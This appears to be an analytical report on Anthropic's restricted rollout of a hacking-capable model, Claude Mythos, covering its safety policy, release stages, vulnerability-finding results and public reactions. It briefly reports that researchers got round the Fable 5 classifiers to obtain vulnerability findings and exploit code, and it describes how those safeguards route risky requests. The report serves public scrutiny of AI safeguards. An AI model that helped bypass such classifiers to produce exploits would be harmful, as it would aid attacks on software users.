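The March customers may have had different terms. The spokesperson's statement and the leaked draft gave different purposes for early access, and Anthropic has not published the pilot agreements that would show what the terms were.

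### Was this "standard practice across the industry"?

Anthropic's spokesperson used this phrase on 26 March to describe early customer testing. It was true in that narrow sense, as the launch of Opus 4.6 had shown. Such testing normally ends with a product that anyone can buy.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic described the release process as "novel in a number of ways". These included a new version of its safety policy and the fact that Mythos Preview was its first model to have a system card without going on general sale. The 24-hour review, held a month before the spokesperson's statement, was also new. The statement was therefore accurate about the customer trial but made the whole process sound more ordinary than it was. The spokesperson may not have known how the process would end, since Anthropic decided on a restricted launch after the customers' feedback, according to Logan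 Graham's later account.

OpenAI had also held back a language model, GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and the company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first released only a small version. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper while at OpenAI.

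GPT-2 is a good precedent for Anthropic's reasoning but not for its method. OpenAI released progressively larger versions of GPT-2 that anyone could download, so it could not withdraw them. Anthropic gave selected organisations the full model through online services and could cut off any of them. In 2019 OpenAI was also mostly speculating about what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic had already watched Mythos Preview write working exploits for current software. OpenAI's February limits on GPT-5.3-Codex are a closer match, though ordinary paying users could still use that model for programming.

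### A restriction the policy did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, sets four thresholds at which a model would need stronger protections. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new and far deadlier ones. The third covers AI systems with the opportunity to sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and the fourth covers AI that greatly speeds up research. None covers helping people to hack. Mowshowitz, writing about the August report, thought it odd to leave hacking out of the core threats.

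Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low in all four risk categories. It thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. A general launch would still have required more analysis, because the *Alignment Risk Update* left out harm from outside use on the grounds that so few outsiders had the model. But nothing in the policy prevented Anthropic from selling a model with exceptional hacking skills.

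Anthropic therefore restricted access voluntarily, largely because of those skills. This counts in its favour, since it gave up sales that its own rules would have allowed. Because the RSP did not require the restriction, it also set no conditions for ending it, so outsiders had no agreed standard for judging when or how Anthropic ended it.

On 2 April, five days before the announcement, Anthropic updated the RSP to make clear that it could take precautions the policy did not require, such as pausing development. It described this as a clarification prompted by readers, and Mythos does not appear in its change log.

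### Did Mythos belong in the February Risk Report?

Version 3.0 of the RSP also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 24 February, the day staff got access to Mythos. The most capable model the report discussed was Opus 4.6.

Under the policy, a report will cover every publicly deployed model and any internal model that Anthropic determines could pose "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

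One argument for including Mythos in the report is the 24-hour review, since Anthropic would hardly have created a new safety check for a model it considered no more dangerous than Opus 4.6. But the check shows only that Anthropic suspected Mythos was more dangerous, not that it had determined this. The company had just finished a review that found no serious problem, and by its own account it did not yet understand the risk. Staff may also have received the model a few hours after the report came out, in which case there was no internal deployment to cover. The omission looks defensible under the wording, but readers would surely have wanted to know that Anthropic was about to start using a much stronger model internally.

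A second rule was meant to cover models that arrive between reports. Within 30 days of determining that an internal model is in scope, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how the model changes the risks. If the company had made that determination on 24 February, the day staff got the model, the deadline would have been 25 or 26 March, depending on how the days are counted. The leak became public at almost exactly that time. Anthropic published the discussion on 7 April, 42 days after staff got the model.

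*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an essay on LessWrong, examines whether the lack of a published discussion breached Anthropic's policy and finds it unclear. The deadline runs from when Anthropic makes its determination, but the policy does not say when it has to make one. A determination on or after about 8 March would have met the deadline. "Significant" is also ambiguous. A risk that is "higher than for previous models" might well qualify if the word describes the increase over earlier models, but a "very low" risk does not if it describes the total. The author also asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for an analysis, and it made a stronger case for a breach than the author accepted.

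The author put more weight on a third rule, which requires a discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the last report. Unlike the rule for internal models, it allows no 30-day delay. Anthropic cited this rule in the system card to explain its April assessment, which suggests that it regarded Project Glasswing as a public deployment. The author argues that if giving the model to a limited set of organisations in April was a public deployment, giving it to some of the world's largest technology companies weeks earlier was one too, so the discussion was late.

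One commenter replied that "public" naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model, and that the passage in the card might be left over from when Anthropic planned a general release. The leaked draft makes this plausible because it described widening access gradually. The card is also inconsistent, since one footnote states that the model "has not been released" while other passages describe a release to partners. The commenter's reading of "public" seems more natural, but it leaves a gap in the policy, which had rules for internal use and public deployment but none for a model available only to a few outside companies.

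Anthropic's closest thing to an answer appears to be its later revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July version gives each Risk Report a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and leaves out internal models deployed after that date. A model that staff first received on publication day would therefore normally fall outside the report. The August report did cover unreleased internal models, including Model 2, which Anthropic told Axios was an exploratory version it did not intend to release. For a model that arrives between reports, the 30 days still begin only when Anthropic determines that the model's risks are significantly greater, and the policy still sets no deadline for that decision.

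## How the plan to put cyber defenders first was carried out

Anthropic followed the first stage of the leaked plan by giving selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before ordinary customers could use any Mythos-class model. Later events differed from the plan. Anthropic sold the public a version that blocks hacking, and the US government forced the company to withdraw its newest models for nearly three weeks. In October, Anthropic opened a vetting scheme to which even individual researchers can apply.

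| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Terms and changes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven outside launch partners and over 40 other organisations got Mythos Preview | Defensive work only, with up to $100 million in credits |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first |
| 9 June | All customers got Fable 5; existing Mythos Preview users could move to Mythos 5 | Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model |
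| 12 June | Nobody could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | US export controls |
| 26 June | Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back | Government approval |
| 1 July | All customers got Fable 5 back | A stricter classifier |
| 21 August | Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code | No direct access to the model |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 for all customers, Mythos 5.1 for vetted organisations | Fewer false alarms in Fable |
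| 6 October | Security professionals could apply for Mythos 5.1 | Three tiers of access |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 for all customers, Mythos 5.2 for vetted users | A lower price for Mythos |

### Project Glasswing

Only two of the eleven launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are mainly security companies. The others were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. Most of them make or run software that much of the world depends on, so the draft's term "organizations" fits the list better than the press reports' "cyber firms". The credits were to cover most of the partners' use during the preview. After that, Anthropic would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic also gave $4 million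 to open-source security groups.

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. But it wanted all its customers to have models of that class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less capable Opus model first. The reported parts of the draft had set a different condition for a general release, which was that the model become cheaper to run.

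The organisations that joined in June came from industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish their names, but SecurityWeek found that several, including the telecoms company BT, Hitachi and the stock-exchange owner Intercontinental Exchange, had announced their own participation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

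### One model, two products

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model but differ in their classifiers. Fable 5's classifiers check each conversation for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier detects one, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice.

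The handover works as a safeguard because Opus 4.8 is much worse at attacks, as its low score in Anthropic's Firefox test showed. A customer whose harmless question sets off a false alarm still gets a competent answer, which Anthropic considered far better for them than a refusal.

Many requests, such as one to look for vulnerabilities in a piece of code, are neither plainly harmless nor plainly dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its classifier to block these requests and also many that were probably innocent. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a "safety margin". Someone who finds a small gap in the classifier will usually get through only requests within the margin, which are nearly harmless anyway.

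The classifiers' safety margin inconveniences many people for each attacker it stops. According to Anthropic, the classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Suppose they flag 400 of every 10,000 sessions and one of the 10,000 is a real attack. At least 399 of the flagged sessions are then innocent. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model.

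This was stricter than Anthropic's April plan for general-release models, which did not include blocking searches for vulnerabilities. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built good enough safeguards for a general release. The stricter approach helps to explain how it could release Fable 5 a week later and call the model's safeguards "robust enough". Anthropic had said on 2 June that it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but at the release it admitted that they were stricter than ideal, so it had apparently given up some precision to release the model sooner. It had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch.

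Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually, and it began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers who had previously kept nothing on Anthropic's servers had to accept this storage.

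### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

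The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a new model. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

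Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak had not released any special ability. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small, cheap model. If these results are right, the researchers had reached the safety margin or the middle group of requests, not the hacking skills that made Mythos unusual. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and the government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with Anthropic's results.

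Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that officials had promised to lift the restrictions once Anthropic dealt with their concerns. The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. Anthropic offered the government more early access to new models and their safeguards. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned for everyone on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed that the government had relaxed the controls.

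The order applied to both vetted defenders and the public. Glasswing partners who had moved to Mythos 5 lost access to it, but Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so these partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview. Partners outside the United States also had to wait longer, because the June approval covered only domestic organisations.

### Opening Mythos to more defenders

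In August Anthropic gave more people the benefit of Mythos 5 without letting them instruct it. Business customers could run it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from a user who can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a repair cannot ask for an exploit. The company planned to put Mythos 5 into other firms' security products in the same way, and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security.

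The September models loosened the restrictions on ordinary customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users would see roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, and that interventions on medical and biology questions would fall by 85 per cent. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reported that Fable 5.1 could identify vulnerabilities, but that requests for exploits and penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences) still went to an Opus model. That brought Fable closer to the plan Anthropic had published in April.

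The biggest change for defenders came on 6 October. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which gave approved security workers fewer restrictions on its Opus and Sonnet models. It now added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
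| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets security conditions that become stricter with each tier. Applicants for Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication and replace their access keys at least every seven days. Red teams, which attack their own organisation's or a client's systems with permission, also need background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for the top tier. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier as a group, although Anthropic tells new applicants that most operators of critical infrastructure don't need it.

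An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport could now apply for the lowest tier and might get an answer in two days. In April, the best chance of using Mythos Preview had been to work for one of the roughly 50 organisations with access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the April price.

### How the rollout differed from the draft

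In the draft, a small group would get the model first, API access would widen gradually, and general release would come last. Anthropic widened access in June, but then released Fable 5 to everyone four months before individual defenders could apply for Mythos. Splitting one model into two products let the company sell the model's programming and reasoning skills early while keeping control of its hacking skills. Only vetted groups were supposed to get the full hacking ability, so defenders still came first in the respect most important to the plan.

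The US government also played a larger role than the reported parts of the draft suggested. It interrupted the rollout and then helped decide which organisations could return, which briefly narrowed access. Anthropic had invited partners from more than 15 countries on 2 June, but in September eWeek still described the users of Mythos 5.1 as "certain vetted US organizations". A power company outside the US that was accepted in June may therefore have gone months without the newest Mythos model while its customers could use Fable.

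Anthropic met the draft's condition about efficiency, at least in its prices. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview, though prices don't show what the models cost the company to run. Anthropic also published lessons from the early trials, as the draft had promised. It released the first public report after 45 days, within the 90-day limit it had set itself.

### Unauthorised access in April

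Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. On 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a few unauthorised users had also got into the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

The failure exposed a weakness in the terms of access. Because the classifiers reported suspicious hacking requests without blocking them, an outsider who got in would have faced the same light restrictions as a trusted security engineer. But the incident involved a handful of people using an online service, which Anthropic could cut off. A stolen copy of the model would have been much worse, because nobody could have recalled it.

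The later security conditions would make sense as a response, but they are also ordinary good practice. The organisations themselves declare that they meet many of these conditions. Each expansion has also added accounts that an intruder could use. Anthropic now depends more on checking identities and limiting what each tier can do than it did in April, when it could hope to know every partner well.

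### What the partners found

Anthropic reported on 22 May that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The overall total comes from the partners' own reports, and Anthropic did not publish a breakdown or a common standard for severity.

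Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, about twelve times the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in two weeks before the leak. Opus 4.6 had already searched part of the browser, so some of the easiest flaws were probably gone. However, nobody has shown that the two searches used similar amounts of money or time. Epoch AI notes that Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, but that the model found no new kinds of flaw.

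Many of the 271 flaws were probably not serious. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* reports that only three warranted CVE records, the numbered entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. One record can cover several bugs, so the number of records is not a reliable count of flaws, but the gap between 3 and 271 is still a good reason not to assume that every fix prevented a break-in.

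The open-source project curl benefited much less than Mozilla did. The model found one minor flaw in curl, and the project's maintainer was unimpressed. Several AI scanners had already searched curl's code, so the contrast with Mozilla suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how thorough earlier searches were.

Epoch AI counted CVE records at 21 notable organisations. High and critical records were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. In a later Epoch AI count, the June total was more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement. The timing fits the start of Project Glasswing, but it also fits the sudden increase in spending that Epoch AI warned about. Besides the partners' credits, OpenAI was paying for a similar effort called Daybreak.

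In August, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, discussed data for the first half of the year in an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026). Recorded vulnerabilities had risen sharply, but the number that attackers exploited had not grown. Garrity took this as a sign of hype. It could also mean that defenders were repairing flaws in time, or that few attackers yet had a model as good as Mythos Preview. The data cover less than three months after the announcement, too short a period to decide between these explanations.

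### From finding flaws to fixing them

An unrepaired flaw is a risk to defenders, especially once attackers have similar models. Anthropic's own search of open-source software shows how long repairs take. The model reports a possible flaw, and one of six outside security firms reproduces it, judges its severity and writes a report. The project's maintainers then have to write and release a repair, and users have to install it. Some maintainers ask to receive findings without the outside review.

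The checks are necessary because Mythos Preview reports some flaws that aren't real and overrates others. By 22 May reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that it rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but agreed with the rating for only 1,094. One real flaw it found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that could forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, so an attacker could have set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate. The maintainers have fixed the flaw.

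Garrity's best-known figures show how few findings had got through the whole process. They reached most readers through an article by Jai Vijayan in the security magazine Dark Reading. ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck*, which summarises that article, gives a total of more than 26,000 findings, of which about 10 per cent had reached the disclosure stage and less than 1 per cent had patches. Garrity's own analysis for VulnCheck similarly found that less than 10 per cent had been reported to maintainers.

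The second figure is less certain. The dashboard on which Anthropic publishes its progress showed 421 patches when Garrity wrote the analysis, or about 1.6 per cent of 26,000. Garrity had noticed that the dashboard did not match Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The ledger lists a code computed from the details of each finding, so that Anthropic can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw in advance. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found only 27 fixed findings there, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. A count based on the ledger would therefore be lower than one based on the dashboard.

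Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Garrity directly. It had already given three reasons for the low number of patches in May: many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had even asked the company to send reports more slowly. The first reason has become weaker with time. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November, and Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves its wording from May, so it is possible to compare the two:

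| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reports | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Patched, as a share of candidates | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The November figures cover all Claude models, while the May candidates came from Mythos Preview alone. By November both of Garrity's percentages had improved, and Anthropic had reported about 13 per cent of candidates. The share of reports with a patch had doubled since May. This share is a fairer measure of the maintainers' progress, because they can't repair flaws they haven't been told about. But the number of reported flaws without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. At the average rate since May, a little over three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to patch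 them all, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

Anthropic says human review limits the pace, but its figures suggest a second delay between confirming a flaw and reporting it. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this process. Some of the confirmed findings duplicate earlier reports, and Anthropic attributes the delay to limited capacity. While reports wait, other people can find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic reported them, so Anthropic's work on those added nothing.

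Companies patch their own code much faster than maintainers patch open-source software. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a model weaker than Mythos that anyone could buy. By about the same date, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws found in Anthropic's search. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers, who have to fix flaws that strangers report. A better model for finding flaws was therefore not what defenders of much open-source software needed most.

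The delay also used up much of the head start. In August, four months after Project Glasswing began, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model almost as capable as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cyber index. Thousands of the flaws Anthropic had reported still had no patch in November. The dashboard also counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, though many users may not have installed it.

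### Why the results have no comparison group

To find out how much Mythos Preview helped, researchers would need to know what defenders would have found without it. They could randomly assign half of a large body of code to Mythos Preview and the other half to Opus 4.6, with the same budget for each. Reviewers who did not know which model had found each flaw would then count the real flaws. No Glasswing partner has published such a trial.

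A higher total can be misleading when spending has also risen. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on a search with the old model and finds 20 flaws, then spends $1 million with the new model and finds 400. The total is 20 times larger, but each flaw cost five times as much to find. The new model might still be better, because later flaws are usually harder to find, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell. Partners also gave security more staff and attention after April, and some used OpenAI's models at the same time. Palo Alto Networks, for instance, said that frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

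It is even harder to measure whether the head start prevented attacks. Comparing break-ins at Glasswing partners with those at other companies would be unfair, because Anthropic chose partners whose software was especially important and who could meet its security requirements. The other companies would also benefit from the partners' work whenever they installed Microsoft's fixes to Windows or Mozilla's fixes to Firefox. If Project Glasswing worked well, break-ins could therefore fall equally in both groups, and the comparison would show no effect.

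## How investors, officials and critics judged the announcement and the restriction

Investors first reacted to Mythos the morning after the leak, when very few people outside Anthropic had used it. On Friday 27 March, the American security companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler each lost more than 5 per cent of their value. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the sector, fell 4.5 per cent to its lowest close since November 2023. VPN Central's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report* repeats these figures from Bloomberg. Falls reported during the day were larger. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, writing for the financial site Oninvest, reported Zscaler down 9.5 per cent at one point and the fund down 6.1 per cent.

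Mythos was one of several causes. The whole American market fell that day because of geopolitical tension and weak consumer confidence. Security shares had also dropped in February, when Anthropic released a tool that scans code for flaws. The fund ended the Friday more than 21 per cent down for the year, so it had already lost about 17 per cent before Fortune reported on Mythos.

### What investors were afraid of

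A better hacking model could hurt a security company's business by doing its work more cheaply, so that customers stop paying. The model might also help hackers get past the company's products, but the effect of that on its business is less clear, because companies that fear attacks usually spend more on defence.

According to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026), analysts at the investment bank Stephens thought the market had misread the model's "cyber capabilities". They argued that the phrase referred to possible misuse by attackers, not to replacing security products. That is a fair reading of the leaked post. Berenberg, in the note that Sharecast News reported, added that Claude could already find and repair flaws while programmers wrote code. The bank classed this as application security, which is a different business from CrowdStrike's main one of catching intruders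 on customers' computers.

Some of the reassurance came from people with money at stake. One fund manager asked why the best security companies would not be the ones to fight the new threat, and held shares in three of them. Palo Alto's chief executive, Nikesh Arora, bought about $10 million of the company's stock, which a JPMorgan analyst saw as the clearest sign of confidence in the sector, according to Benzinga's *Palo Alto CEO's $10 Million Buy May Signal A Bottom* (2026). A similar iShares fund had recovered its loss of about 4 per cent by 3 April, TradingPedia (2026) reported.

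The April announcement revived the same argument. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the launch partners, and Webull described the market's response that Tuesday as a sharp reversal of the March falls. Two days later, CrowdStrike shares fell 7.5 per cent and shares in Zscaler, which was not a launch partner, fell 11.4 per cent. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* notes that the falls looked odd because so many of the industry's big names were working with Anthropic.

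Security companies' shares later recovered. *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?* (Privette, 2026) tracks a basket of 13 large security companies. The basket was down 25.6 per cent for the year at its low in April but up 64.4 per cent by 2 November, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had gained 10 per cent. The basket starts with the same number of shares in each company, so a company whose shares cost $400 counts for about thirty times as much as one whose shares cost $13. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks contributed 47.4 percentage points of that gain. Both had access to Mythos, but they are also two of the biggest companies in the sector, so their gains don't show that the access helped them.

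Privette thinks investors misread the situation in April, because finding a flaw is only part of the job, and perhaps now the easiest part. A large company still has to approve the repair, install it everywhere and check that it worked. AI companies were also announcing huge numbers of vulnerabilities, which increased demand for help. By June investors' expectations had risen so much that CrowdStrike's shares fell 7 per cent when its forecasts fell short, even though Mythos had raised demand for security software, as BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026) explains.

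We can't infer much about the model from these share price movements. A very dangerous Mythos could have pushed security companies' shares down by frightening investors or up by frightening the companies' customers, and in 2026 the shares both fell and rose.

### The warning to officials

Two days after the market fell, Axios published its report about Anthropic's private warnings to the US government. Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, got the story from unnamed "top AI and government officials", who expected similar models from OpenAI and others. One source who had been briefed on the models thought a large attack could come that year.

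The report gave no probability, and its most alarming phrases, such as "a hacker's dream weapon", were Axios's own. It also quoted the leaked post, so it was only partly independent of Fortune's story.

After the April announcement, officials acted as though such warnings were justified. Within hours, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about the model. At the two officials' urging, several large American banks, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, began testing it. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting the next day, and authorities in India, Japan and Australia met with their countries' banks about the model.

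Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access, as did Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, after meeting with the company. Neither is known to have tested the model. Their praise shows that the decision looked responsible to people in charge of public institutions, but it cannot show that the danger was real.

The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and the two sides were in court. Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon and employs the government's elite hackers, was using Mythos. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House assigned its Office of the National Cyber Director to coordinate a response and drew on the NSA's expertise. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, told the newspaper that Mythos had "activated a lot of people in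 D.C." In mid-April Dario Amodei visited the White House, which said afterwards that they had "discussed opportunities for collaboration", according to Slashdot's *US Government Now Wants Anthropic's 'Mythos', Preparing for AI Cybersecurity Threats*.

The NSA's interest is the most informative of these reactions because the agency could judge a hacking tool for itself, though it has not published what it found. MeriTalk reported that in May Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon official for cyber policy, called Mythos "a watershed moment" and said it would change warfare.

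Fortune (2026) reported on 10 April that some researchers were unsure how much the new models raised the chance of a catastrophic attack, because they thought AI-driven attacks were already a danger without Mythos.

### The charge of marketing

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also implies that the product is very powerful. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" when speaking to the podcaster Ashlee Vance. He compared it to building a bomb and then selling people a shelter for $100 million. Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, and OpenAI had just announced that it would keep its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public. Anthropic's partners were also at first paying mostly with credits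 that the company had given them.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known American security researcher with no competing model to sell, called the announcement "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, a 13 April post on his blog, Schneier on Security. He complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points without examining them, but accepted that the new models could write working exploits without human help. He was harsher in a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, saying the evidence so far was that Mythos "might not be" a step change.

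Schneier relied heavily on AISLE's results with small models and later on AISI's results for GPT-5.5. Both support his case less than they seemed to, because AISLE had shown its models where to look and GPT-5.5 matched only the earlier version of Mythos. The outside tests don't settle how well Mythos finds flaws, but they make it hard to dismiss its ability to write exploits as hype.

Other critics were suspicious when Anthropic released Fable to the public only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* points out this timing and sympathizes with the cynics. But the public version blocked hacking requests, so the release was consistent with what Anthropic had said in April, even if two months was quick.

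The main reason to doubt the marketing theory is that the restriction cost Anthropic sales. The company could have issued the same warning and then sold the model to anyone who wanted it. Instead, for nine weeks it turned away customers who would have paid for its best programming model, while OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. The spokesperson's caution on 26 March doesn't fit the theory very well either. Fortune had given Anthropic a chance to describe a frightening new model in a national magazine, and the company replied with four mild sentences.

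Publicity could still have been worth more than the lost sales. Webull raised the possibility of a stock-market listing and suggested that the timing of the announcement "may be no accident". Schneier argued in a Guardian essay, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, that hinting at a model's abilities without proving them was a good way to raise the company's valuation. He also questioned whether Anthropic gave up any sales. If the company did not have enough computers to serve the model to everyone, the restriction cost it very little.

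### The shortage of computing power

The best evidence for this theory is Anthropic's own leaked draft, which discussed how much the model cost to serve. On the day of the April announcement, *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued that hardware was the real reason for the restriction and that Anthropic had framed it as a responsible preview. OpenAI gave its investors much the same explanation, according to *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* (Adepu). OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for investors' money, so its account deserves little weight, but the theory doesn't depend on it.

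The prices are consistent with this. The last column of this table gives the cost of a hypothetical job with one million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens.

| Model | Released or announced in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | February | $5 | $25 | $10 |
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 | $125 | $50 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | $10 | $50 | $20 |
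| Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 | $16 |

Anthropic may have set a high price for Mythos Preview partly to keep demand down, so the price alone doesn't prove that the model was unusually expensive to run. But there is some other evidence that it was. In August the Financial Times reported industry estimates of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos and about 5 trillion for Fable 5. A model with fewer parameters generally needs less computing power for each answer. If the estimates are roughly right, Anthropic waited until it had a smaller Mythos-class model before selling one to everyone.

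The shortage does not explain Anthropic's choice of customers. A company short of computers can raise its price or limit each customer's use and still sell to anybody. Anthropic picked its customers and allowed them to use the model only for defensive security. It also promised them credits that would pay for 800 billion tokens of output at the list price, so it had some capacity to spare, though far less than a general release would need.

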